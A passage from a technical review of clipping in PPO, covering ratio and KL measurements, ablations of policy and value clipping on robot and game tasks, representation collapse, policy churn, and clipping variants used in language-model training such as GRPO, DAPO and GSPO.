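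The mean KL divergence can also be small when the policy changes a lot in a few states. If the center moves by two standard deviations in 1% of states and doesn't move in the others, the mean KL divergence is again 0.02, but the TV in the affected states is 0.68. Detecting this requires checking individual states as well as the average.

Wang and colleagues measured how much PPO changed the policy per update on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten training runs per task. Each run lasted 1 million time steps, except on Humanoid, where it lasted 20 million. At the end of each update, they computed the probability ratio for every sampled action and the KL divergence in every sampled state.

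With ε = 0.2, more than 30% of the ratios fell outside the clipping range on Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher (a two-jointed arm reaching for a target). The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all six tasks, and the maximum KL divergence across states grew during training. Over a million samples, the condition in the paper's Theorem 2 for a clipped ratio to move further out of range held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

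By the calculation above, a modest, uniform shift would put 31% of the ratios out of range. But for the largest of 2,048 ratios to reach 4, a uniform shift would need a KL divergence of about 0.09, which would put about 64% of them out of range. On tasks where the share was much closer to 30%, the policy probably changed much more in some states than in others.

Sun and colleagues found an even wider spread on Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Their best-performing ε was 0.1, which gives a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1, and the learning rate fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero. The ratios still ran from about 0.007 to 4.48. At the low end, a sampled action became about 150 times less likely within one update.

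The ratios spread much further as Sun and colleagues increased the number of passes over each batch while keeping the clip range and learning-rate schedule the same. They allowed up to 20 passes over each batch of 2,048 samples, which comes to 1,280 gradient steps in minibatches of 32. The wider spread is to be expected, because the ratios of all the samples depend on the same policy parameters.

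Sun and colleagues conclude that the ratios are too spread out to give any useful guarantee about TV. This is correct for a guarantee based on the most extreme ratios, but the actual TV may still have been small, because an extreme ratio may belong to a single unusual action. The average distance of the ratio from 1 is more informative, since it equals twice the average TV. Sun and colleagues also measured this average, and it was considerably larger in ordinary PPO than in versions that stop an update early.

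### Does training need clipping?

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether PPO's rewards depend on clipping. They set ε to 10³², which effectively turns clipping off, and tuned the learning rates and implementation features of this unclipped version. They trained at least 80 agents for each of the averages below. "TRPO+" is TRPO with PPO's extra implementation features.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
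|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| PPO-M (clipping, no extra features) | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. The unclipped version beat PPO-M on all three tasks, so the extra features made up for the lack of clipping.

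The results only partly support the paper's summary of "little difference" between standard PPO and the unclipped version. On Walker2d, standard PPO scored about 15% higher, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Standard PPO scored 6% higher on Hopper, and the unclipped version scored 3% higher on Humanoid, with overlapping intervals in both cases.

Engstrom and colleagues' Humanoid result may not apply to later stages of training, because their agents were still far from good at the task. Wang and colleagues' PPO agents averaged about 6,600 on Humanoid late in their runs of 20 million steps, roughly eight times the scores in the table.

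Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, calling the role of clipping "critical and indispensable". They ran one version of PPO with ε = 0.6, so that clipping acted only on ratios outside 0.4 to 1.6, and another with no clipping. In both, the largest ratios and KL divergences were much greater than in ordinary PPO. With ε = 0.6, the KL divergence in the most-changed state reached up to 40 nats. Both versions failed on all the tasks, and their returns fluctuated widely during training.

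The test with ε = 0.6 is the easier of the two to interpret because it changes only the clip range. Wang and colleagues describe the unclipped version as A2C, and ordinary A2C takes a single gradient step on each batch. If theirs did too, that test removed both the clipping and the repeated use of each batch.

### How both findings can hold

Part of the disagreement is about two different claims, so both results can be true. The 2018 argument that Wang and colleagues dispute rested on a version of PPO that kept clipping but performed badly without the optimization tricks. That experiment can show that clipping is not *sufficient* for good performance. Wang and colleagues removed or loosened clipping and kept the rest of the program, which tests whether clipping is *necessary*.

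Engstrom and colleagues' unclipped runs test necessity too, so a conflict remains. The likeliest explanation is the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues chose it separately for each algorithm, and the search settled on much lower values for the policy when clipping was off:

| Policy learning rate | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| PPO without clipping | 0.0000725 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
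| Reduction | 5.5 times | 5 times | 7.5 times |

Both groups' PPO implementations used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so the learning rate largely determines the length of each step. Wang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0003 for their MuJoCo experiments. If their loosely clipped and unclipped runs used this rate, those runs took steps roughly 4 to 15 times as long as those of Engstrom and colleagues' unclipped agents.

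Engstrom and colleagues also restrained the unclipped agents by capping the length of the gradient at 0.1 on Walker2d, 0.5 on Humanoid and 4 on Hopper. They listed no such cap for standard PPO. The cap mainly reduces the effect of occasional very large gradients, which Adam's running averages do not cancel.

The experiments suggest that a program needs something to keep its updates small, and that clipping is one of several ways to do it. With a high learning rate, training fails when clipping is removed. With a lower learning rate, training can succeed without clipping, although it still does somewhat worse on Walker2d. Sun and colleagues' results also support this, since their unclipped method outperformed PPO on several robots by stopping each update once the average ratio had moved too far.

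Confirming this explanation would require training with and without clipping at each of several learning rates and recording the reward, ratios and KL divergence of every run. Comparing only the best version of each algorithm can't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of tuning. Engstrom and colleagues point out a related limit of their own test. They note that PPO with a huge ε is the same as PPO without clipping, so a thorough enough search over PPO's settings would always find some that do at least as well as the unclipped version.

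A higher reward does not show that an algorithm limits its updates more tightly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TRPO averaged a reward of 1,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,600 for PPO, but was slightly ahead on Walker2d, with 3,432 to PPO's 3,276. Engstrom and colleagues found that TRPO did worse than standard PPO on Humanoid, but did better once they added PPO's extra implementation features to it.

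### More recent ablations

An *ablation* removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports one of the largest effects of clipping. Its model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In the ablation, removing PPO-style clipping lowered the model's success rate from 78.5% to 45.1%, and training became unstable.

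This experiment kept the training budget, the network and all other settings fixed. The unclipped version therefore used settings chosen for a clipped one, which makes the experiment more like Wang and colleagues' test than Engstrom and colleagues'. The result shows that this system, as configured, relied on clipping. A lower learning rate might have recovered some of the lost success.

Clipping can also be too tight. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that guides a simulated robot through an unfamiliar building to find an object such as a chair. The usual ε of 0.2 clearly outperformed 0.001, which severely limited learning. At 0.001, a sample loses its gradient after the action's probability changes by a tenth of a percent, so few samples still contribute to most of the later gradient steps.

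*Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026) is more informative about the size of updates because it reports KL divergence as well as reward. The experiment trained a four-legged robot with different values of a setting called the reverse clip coefficient, using five runs for each value. Training converged at about the same speed with values of 0.3 and 0.7. It failed at 1.0, and one of the five runs at that value ended in numerical errors.

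In the failed runs, the KL divergence per update spiked sharply, and the program often canceled an update and restored the old policy. The paper treats both as signs that the steps were far too large. The results also suggest a threshold between 0.7 and 1.0, since raising the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7 made little difference to learning, but learning failed at 1.0.

The evidence from image generation is less direct. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method without clipping. The model being trained turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Each step counts as an action, and the reward depends on the finished picture.

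REINFORCE was simpler to run but performed worse and needed more training prompts. Clipping may explain part of PPO's advantage, but PPO also reuses each batch for several gradient steps, whereas REINFORCE uses it only once. Gupta and colleagues treat batch reuse and clipping as belonging together, and their own method keeps both.

Training can also break down with clipping, even though clipping was meant to prevent such failures. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares PPO with a method that limits the variance of the ratios across a batch. On Cheetah Run, another simulated running task, PPO learned at first and then collapsed late in training, while the other method kept improving.

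### When the network's representation collapses

Moalla and colleagues traced some collapses to the network's *representation*, the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which the policy computes its action probabilities. A useful representation differs between situations that call for different actions. The researchers measured the representation's *rank*, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of its variation across a batch. When the rank is low, many different situations have nearly the same representation.

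The experiments used PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo robots, with five runs per setting and a fixed learning rate. Each robot was tested with two kinds of network unit, for eight robot settings in total. The rank of the policy's representation declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

More passes over each batch made the rank fall sooner, but reducing the number of passes did not prevent the collapse if training went on long enough. In the Atari game Phoenix, the value function's representation still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so the value function was not the cause there.

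In a fully collapsed policy, every unit in the last hidden layer has stopped responding. The output then depends only on constants, so the policy gives the same, nearly uniform action probabilities whatever is on the screen. The collapse would be hard to notice from the policy's entropy, a common measure of how varied its actions are, because the entropy stays high.

Moalla and colleagues then averaged the ratios that had fallen below the clip range. While the representation was rich, this average had no clear relation to its rank. Near the representation's collapse, the average dropped far below 1−ε, so some actions were losing probability much faster than one would expect from the clip range. In the Atari games, this drop happened roughly when the rank reached single digits.

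This fits the mechanism described in the previous section, in which updates for one state change the policy in others. Clipping is least effective when the representation is damaged, which is also when it is most needed, and the poorly limited updates may damage the representation further.

To test the connection, Moalla and colleagues changed how the representation developed. Penalizing changes in the hidden layers raised its rank, reduced how far the ratios went out of range and prevented the performance collapse in Phoenix and Name This Game. Changing Adam's running averages was not enough to prevent collapse.

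In another experiment, the policy and the value function shared most of their network. Sharing improved the ratios and made poor results less common in Phoenix and Name This Game, where rewards are frequent. It made the rank collapse completely and pushed the ratios far out of range in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. When Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful in that game too.

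These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, because the ratios changed when the representation did. But they don't prove causation, because a penalty on hidden-layer changes also slows the policy directly. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim to the period around the collapse. Their networks were fairly small and had no normalization layers, which control the size of a network's internal signals, so this failure may be less common in other designs.

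After the collapse, the agent plays almost at random, and the network has lost so much of its ability to learn that further training does not repair it. The ratios still return to the clip range, because a network with no responsive units hardly changes from one update to the next. Someone who watched only the ratios would see a brief disturbance followed by apparent stability.

### From probabilities to behavior

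The studies measured several quantities, and each can miss a change in behavior:

| Quantity | Measured by | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | all of the studies | a new way of acting that earns the same reward |
| Ratios of sampled actions | Engstrom and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, Moalla and colleagues | a change in the probability of an action that is not in the batch |
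| Mean KL divergence | Engstrom and colleagues | a large change in a small share of states |
| Maximum KL divergence | Wang and colleagues | a change in states that the old policy did not visit |

None of these quantities measures what the agent does before and after an update. For a walking robot, one could compare its gait, how often it falls, or how hard its feet strike the ground. For a game, one could compare the routes the agent takes or the risks it runs. These comparisons would show whether an update with a small KL divergence also changes behavior only slightly.

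The KL divergence between the old and new policies does not always match how much an update affects outcomes. If the delivery robot can reach its destination equally fast by two corridors, an update could switch it from one to the other without affecting the reward. The KL divergence at the junction would be large, but whether the switch matters depends on who is in the corridors. Conversely, a walking robot near the limit of its balance might fall after a very small change in its motor commands, even though the KL divergence in every state is tiny.

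Moalla and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior when they found that a collapsed policy acts the same way in every state. Anyone watching the game would recognize this failure, but the agent's probability ratios at that point were all within the clip range.

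## Value clipping

Many PPO programs also clip the value function, which learns to predict future reward and is used to compute the advantages. Schulman and colleagues' paper trains this function without clipping, by minimizing the squared difference between each prediction and a target computed from the batch's rewards. Engstrom and colleagues list value clipping among nine optimizations that are in OpenAI's standard PPO program but that Schulman and colleagues' paper barely describes or leaves out.

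### The clipped value loss

For one state, let V be the current prediction, V_old the prediction before the update and T the target. The clipped loss is

max( (V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)² ).

The optimizer minimizes the average of this loss over the batch. The standard implementation uses the same ε here as for the probability ratio. Taking the larger error has the same purpose as taking the minimum in the policy objective. It removes the gradient only when moving the prediction out of range has reduced the error.

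Suppose the old prediction was 1 and ε is 0.2, so that the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Target | Current prediction | Raw squared error | Clipped squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 12.25 | 14.44 | no gradient |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 17.64 | full gradient, upward |
| 1.1 | 3 | 3.61 | 0.01 | full gradient, downward |

With a target of 5, a prediction of 1.5 is outside the clipping range on the side nearer the target. The loss uses the clipped error because it is larger, and that error does not depend on V, so the gradient is zero. A prediction of 0.5 has moved away from the target, so the full gradient moves it back. In the last row, the prediction is far past a nearby target, and the gradient again moves it back toward the target.

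The pull back shown in the last row does not always happen. Suppose the old value is 1, the target is 2 and the prediction is 2.5. The raw error is 0.5² = 0.25. The clipped prediction is 1.2, so the clipped error is 0.8² = 0.64. The loss uses the larger error, which here is the clipped one, so there is no gradient. Plain regression would move the prediction back toward 2, but clipping leaves it at 2.5, which is farther from the old value. An overshooting prediction is corrected only when it is farther from the target than the edge of the clipping range is, which in this example means above 2.8.

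### The same gaps as policy clipping

As with the policy, clipping cannot affect the first gradient step of an update. If the prediction itself is the parameter and starts at 1, a target of 5 gives a first gradient of 8 toward the target. With a step size of 0.01, the prediction reaches 1.24 in three steps and stops there, just past the edge of the clipping range. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 1.8 in one step, four times as far as the range allows, and stays there.

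As in the policy, states share parameters, so gradient steps for one state can move another state's value prediction far outside the clipping range, even after clipping has removed the second state's own gradient.

### A range in units of reward

A probability ratio has no units, so a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 means the same in every task. Value predictions are in units of reward, so the effect of a given ε depends on the reward scale, even though changing the scale leaves the best policy the same. The robot's expected reward at the junction is 10, and an ε of 0.2 is 2% of that. If the designer counts each delivery as 100 points instead of 1, the same ε is 0.02% of the new value, and clipping acts on almost every sample. If each delivery counts as 0.01, the value is 0.1 and clipping hardly ever acts.

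The documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, includes a warning in capitals that value clipping depends on the reward scaling (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). Maximum possible returns in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's PPO program uses value clipping with a coefficient of 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return in Surround and about a billionth of the largest in Video Pinball.

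Most Atari training avoids extreme value targets by capping each reward at 1. When Sullivan and colleagues left rewards uncapped, PPO performed much better with logarithmically compressed value targets. A badly sized clip range may have partly caused the worse results without compression, but they did not test this separately, and very large targets also cause problems for regression without clipping.

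A clipping range that is too small would slow learning badly if clipping strictly enforced it. In a task with a reward of 1 per time step and γ = 0.99, the value of a good policy is near 100. If a prediction starts at zero and can move only 0.2 per update, it needs 500 updates to reach 100. With batches of 2,048 steps, that takes about a million time steps, the full length of most of Wang and colleagues' robot runs. In practice, predictions can rise faster because clipping does not strictly enforce the range.

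OpenAI's program reduces the problem by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Returns then have a standard deviation of roughly 1 on any task, so an ε of 0.2 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Does value clipping help?

Engstrom and colleagues tested value clipping together with reward scaling, a weight initialization scheme, and learning rate decay. They trained PPO agents with all 16 on/off combinations of the four on Humanoid and Walker2d, trying a grid of learning rates with five random seeds. They kept the best learning rate for each combination, which left 80 agents per task, and compared the agents' final rewards with each detail on and off.

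Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and the highest rewards required all three. Value clipping did not stand out. However, half of the configurations used unscaled rewards, so an ε of 0.2 was not equally strict in every run. Pooling all 16 configurations could therefore hide a benefit or harm that appears at only one reward scale.

In a much larger experiment, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and they recommend leaving it out. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, they trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 design choices. They drew the settings in each group of related choices at random, trained three agents per combination, and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each setting.

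The same experiment included the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of to their squares and so also reduces the influence of distant targets. It did worse than squared error on all five robots. In these tasks, letting the value function move quickly toward its targets seems to matter more than keeping it steady. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, so a rule that slowed learning would score lower even if it reached the same final performance.

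The best evidence for value clipping comes from the video game StarCraft II. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained teams of units to fight the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting. Each unit acts on local observations and has its own value prediction, but all units share network parameters and receive one team reward. The method, independent PPO, clips both the policy and the value function with ε = 0.2. It won 80% of test games on the map "corridor", while a version of PPO whose value function uses information about the whole battlefield won none.

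In an ablation on six maps, removing both policy and value clipping gave poor results on every map. Policy clipping was essential, and adding value clipping improved results on some maps, including corridor and MMM2. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues relate this to earlier observations that value clipping may help only when value estimates have high variance. That is plausible here, because a unit's future reward depends on teammates that it may not see and that are still learning.

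Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not make it catch up. In the robot tasks of the previous section, a lower learning rate could achieve most of what clipping did, but evidently this does not hold in every setting.

The paper's formula for the value loss takes the smaller of the two squared errors rather than the larger, which would reverse all three cases in the table above. The prediction of 1.5 would keep moving toward 5, and the predictions of 0.5 and 3 would get no correction. This may be only a misprint, in which case the ablation tests ordinary value clipping. But if the code also takes the smaller error, the gains on corridor and MMM2 came from a different rule.

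For language models, *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that switching off policy and value clipping together made no meaningful difference to learning from human feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper says it switched off both because Engstrom and colleagues had found that value clipping noticeably affected control tasks. But of the four implementation details that Engstrom and colleagues studied, value clipping was the only one whose effect did not stand out.

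### What current programs do

The mixed results have left libraries with different defaults. The older Stable Baselines kept OpenAI's practice of using the policy's clip range for values too, with a code comment that the original PPO had no such step. Its successor, Stable-Baselines3, and PyTorch's PPO module both leave value clipping off unless the user sets a range.

Programs for training language models also differ on whether to use value clipping. Their value function is usually a second language model that predicts, at each token, the reward the finished response will get. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) includes value clipping in its recommended recipe. A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses squared error without clipping. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library has value clipping off by default, but its reference recipe turns it on with a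 range of 0.2, according to the company's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the guide to the RLinf training framework, uses the same range in its example for robot tasks.

In NVIDIA's recipe, a clip range of 0.2 allows a value prediction to move by roughly a tenth of the full scale in either direction. The program rescales rewards to between −1 and 1 and does not discount them, so the values also lie in that range, apart from the effect of a penalty for overlong responses.

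Many language-model projects have no value function to clip. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) explains that this saves the memory a learned value function would need. NVIDIA's library uses the same clipped policy loss for GRPO as for PPO, so removing the value function does not change the policy's clip range.

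### How a change in values reaches behavior

PPO does not use the value function to choose actions. A typical implementation computes all advantages once, before the first gradient step, and keeps them fixed throughout the update. Changes in the value predictions during the update, however large, therefore affect the policy only through the advantages computed for the next update.

Suppose the prediction for the robot's junction rises from 10 to 12. On the next update, each action's estimated advantage falls by 2, from +2 to 0 for going left, from 0 to −2 for going straight, and from −5 to −7 for turning right. Shifting every action's advantage by the same amount does not change the average policy gradient at the start of an update, because the action probabilities must sum to 1. But it adds noise when the batch contains only one action from that state. If the robot happened to go straight,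 the update now makes going straight less likely.

An error in the value of the state an action leads to is worse, because it favors one action over another. For example, if the value function overestimates the left corridor, turning left looks better than it is, and collecting more data at the junction won't average out the error.

Two design choices let changes in the value function affect the policy within the same update. If the two share layers, each gradient step on the value loss also changes the policy. Some implementations also recompute the advantages at the start of every pass over the batch, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found to work best. The policy is then trained on advantages that reflect the new value predictions.

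Some agents, of which the deep Q-network (DQN) is the best known, learn a value for each action and normally take the action with the highest value, so a change in values can alter their behavior at once. If two actions have values of 10.0 and 9.9, raising the lower one by 0.2 switches the agent's choice, and the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new policies in that state goes from 0 to 1.

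Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often such switches happen. DQN keeps an older copy of its network, so they compared the two networks' preferred actions when the copy was exactly one gradient step behind. Across 15 Atari games, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states per step for a common variant of DQN and about 6% for another agent, R2D2. Each gradient step of the DQN variant used only 32 recorded moves.

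The figure surprised specialists. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many steps it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million steps, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

Most of this change brings no improvement. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per step after the agent's play was arguably optimal. Most of these switches were between actions with different effects. Replacing the deep network with a linear function sharply reduced this switching, and so did a training method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the values of the others. Churn is also useful because it makes the agent try different actions. When the researchers removed both churn and deliberate random moves,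 performance often collapsed.

### Churn in PPO

PPO's policy outputs probabilities, so a small change in the network's output usually changes behavior only slightly, and one gradient step rarely flips a choice. Churn still occurs, however. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) defines churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the minibatch. Shared parameters cause it, and they also push ratios out of the clip range. The paper concludes that a policy can stay within the clip range on the current minibatch but exceed it, undetected, in other states, including those it trained on moments before.

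Experiments with PPO on simulated robots showed clear policy churn, and more of it in larger networks. CHAIN, a method meant to reduce this churn, penalizes the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy one gradient step earlier, measured on a separate batch of states. It usually improved rewards. With networks four times the usual width, trained for 10 million time steps, the average final reward rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 on Humanoid. These gains suggest that much of the policy change that clipping doesn't limit was harmful to learning, although the penalty also slows policy change in general.

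### What a strict limit on values would bound

Even if value clipping kept every prediction from moving by more than ε in an update, it would do little to bound behavior in PPO. PPO's usual advantage estimate subtracts the prediction for the current state and adds predictions for later states, with weights that sum to at most 1. With the recorded rewards fixed, each advantage could therefore change by at most 2ε, or 0.4 at ε = 0.2.

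Value clipping does not limit the next policy update. Many programs divide advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, and if that standard deviation is 0.1, a shift of 0.4 in an advantage becomes a shift of 4. The shift can also make a slightly good action look slightly bad, and hundreds of gradient steps may then push its probability the wrong way. How far the probability moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the policy's own clipping.

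A strict value limit would constrain an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, but only where one action is clearly best. At the junction, "left" has a value of 12 and "straight" has a value of 10. If each value can move by at most 0.2 per update, the gap shrinks by at most 0.4, so the robot would keep turning left for at least four updates. Where the gap is below 0.4, a single update could reverse the choice.

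Tang and Berseth's experiments also suggest that it is better to limit changes in the policy than changes in the values. In two other algorithms that train a policy alongside a value function, penalizing policy churn often improved learning, while penalizing value churn improved it only slightly. Value clipping is weaker than either penalty because it stops rewarding movement past ε but does not oppose it. In PPO, it can make the advantages steadier from one update to the next, but it does not limit how far the policy moves.

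## Clipping in language-model training

The delivery robot chose among three actions, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. PPO still computes only one ratio per choice, for the token the model produced. A response of 8,000 tokens gives 8,000 ratios, each from a different state, because every new token changes the text so far.

As the junction example showed, one ratio reveals little about the other probabilities. Half the ratio's distance from 1 is a single-sample estimate of total variation (TV). This estimate is right on average but can be far off in any given case. Qi and colleagues accept that it may be good enough for tasks with few actions, but they argue that clipping based on it restrains the wrong changes in a large vocabulary with many rare tokens.

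### A rare token and a common one

Their example compares a rare token that becomes more likely with a common token that becomes less likely.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Within 0.8 to 1.2? | no | yes |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| TV estimated from this token | 49.5 | 0.096 |

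If each change happens separately and the other tokens absorb it in proportion to their old probabilities, the true total variation distance (TV) equals the probability moved. Sampling the rare token gives an estimate of 49.5, although TV cannot exceed 1, and sampling the common token gives half the true value. The estimate for the rare token's change is still correct on average, because the old policy produces that token only once in 10,000 samples and any other token gives an estimate of about 0.005.

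If the rare token has a positive advantage, PPO removes its gradient once its probability passes 0.00012, though other samples can still raise that probability. If the common token has a negative advantage, it keeps its full gradient until its probability falls to 0.79. Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping slows useful learning about rare tokens and allows large shifts in common ones, which can destabilize training.

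Both effects are faults on the accuracy reading, but only the weak limit on common tokens is clearly a fault on the caution reading. If the rare token begins a harmful response, a cautious designer may want to prevent a hundredfold rise in its probability, even if the absolute increase is small.

### Variants of the clipped objective

Many current methods build on GRPO, which combines PPO's clipping with group-based advantages. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a math problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update lowers the probability of all the tokens in a wrong answer,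 including those in correct steps.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the higher limit is meant to let rare tokens gain more probability per update and so avoid "entropy collapse", in which the policy settles on a few continuations and stops exploring others.

A wider fixed range helps rare tokens only slightly. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that at ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before clipping acts. Letting it rise by 0.4 would require an ε of 5, which would not limit the rise of a token with a probability of 0.8, since that token can rise by at most 0.2. BandPO therefore computes a separate range for each token from its probability under the old policy. The paper also cites a finding that the upper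 limit tends to reduce the policy's entropy and the lower limit tends to increase it. When the two limits are equal, the net effect is a reduction, even if the rewards are random.

CISPO limits how strongly each token can affect a gradient step, but not how far the whole update can move the policy. In PPO's gradient, each token's weight is its ratio times its advantage. CISPO caps the ratio in this weight, at 5 in Qi and colleagues' larger experiments, but never sets the gradient to zero. With that cap, a token whose ratio has reached 100 still pushes the policy in the same direction, with a weight of 5 times its advantage.

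Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the unit of clipping should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. They divide the response's new probability by its old one and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, to get the geometric mean of the token ratios. If this mean leaves the clip range in the favored direction, no token in the response contributes to the gradient.

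Averaging keeps this ratio very close to 1, so GSPO needs a far narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues use 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for the version of GRPO they tested. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit corresponds to a 49% rise in the probability of the whole response, and longer responses can change more. Opposite changes also cancel out, so if one token becomes twice as likely and another half as likely, the sequence ratio is unchanged.

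*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 almost never clips anything when copied into GSPO, so it barely limits the update. If the program instead leaves out the nth root, nearly every response falls outside the same range and the gradient vanishes, so the model doesn't learn.

### How often clipping acts

The share of tokens that lose their gradient shows how often clipping intervenes. Published figures are scattered and use different denominators:

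| Source | Training | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| *Back to Basics* | PPO with human feedback | under 5% of the loss per batch |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSPO on an arithmetic task | 1.6% of tokens |
| *DCPO* | GSPO | over 10% of responses with a non-zero advantage |
| Zheng and colleagues | GSPO compared with GRPO | about 100 times as many tokens in GSPO |

The first figure comes from *Back to Basics*, which treats it as a sign that the policy changed slowly from one update to the next. The second is from *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The third is from *DCPO* (2025), which criticizes GSPO for wasting data. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GSPO learned faster than GRPO despite using fewer tokens, so they do not consider the unused data wasted. They take this result as evidence that GRPO's token-level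 gradients are noisy.

Their comparison also implies that GRPO clips at most about 1% of tokens, since GSPO cannot clip more than 100% and GRPO clips about a hundredth as many. On three of the robot tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. The measures differ a little, since a ratio can be out of range and keep its gradient, but clipping clearly happens less often in language models.

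Few tokens are clipped in language-model training, partly because it usually takes only two to eight gradient steps per batch, compared with hundreds in the robot experiments. Many tokens are also nearly certain, and a token with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2.

Clipping mostly affects low-probability tokens. In Qi and colleagues' GRPO runs, the clipped tokens typically had probabilities below 0.15. The most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which Qi and colleagues consider important for reasoning. But they also included "the", "of" and commas, and tokens that occur often tend to rank high in any count of clipped tokens.

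In a more convincing, direct test, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and removed the clip range only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. This made learning much faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and performance fell. Removing both worked best. This partly challenges DAPO, which widens only the upper limit.

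*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO, 2025) reports that clipping single tokens kept the ratios in a narrower range than clipping whole responses, and argues that clipping a whole response discards its useful parts along with the rest. The choice seems to matter less than advocates of either approach suggest. In a comparison by Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, GMPO and GSPO, which clips whole responses, both averaged 35.1 on math, and GMPO was slightly ahead on code, by 54.4 to 53.7.

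### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Language-model training usually involves two programs. One, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses quickly, and the other, such as Megatron, computes the gradients. Even with identical parameters, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens because they round numbers and implement some operations differently. This difference is called the *training–inference mismatch*. Because of it, the behavior policy, which generated the data, differs slightly from the old policy that the training program computes.

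The mismatch affects the ratios of rare tokens most. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.00010 and the training program gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before any training. For a token with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91, the ratio is only 1.01. Qi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the ratio fluctuated widely for rare tokens while TV remained stable.

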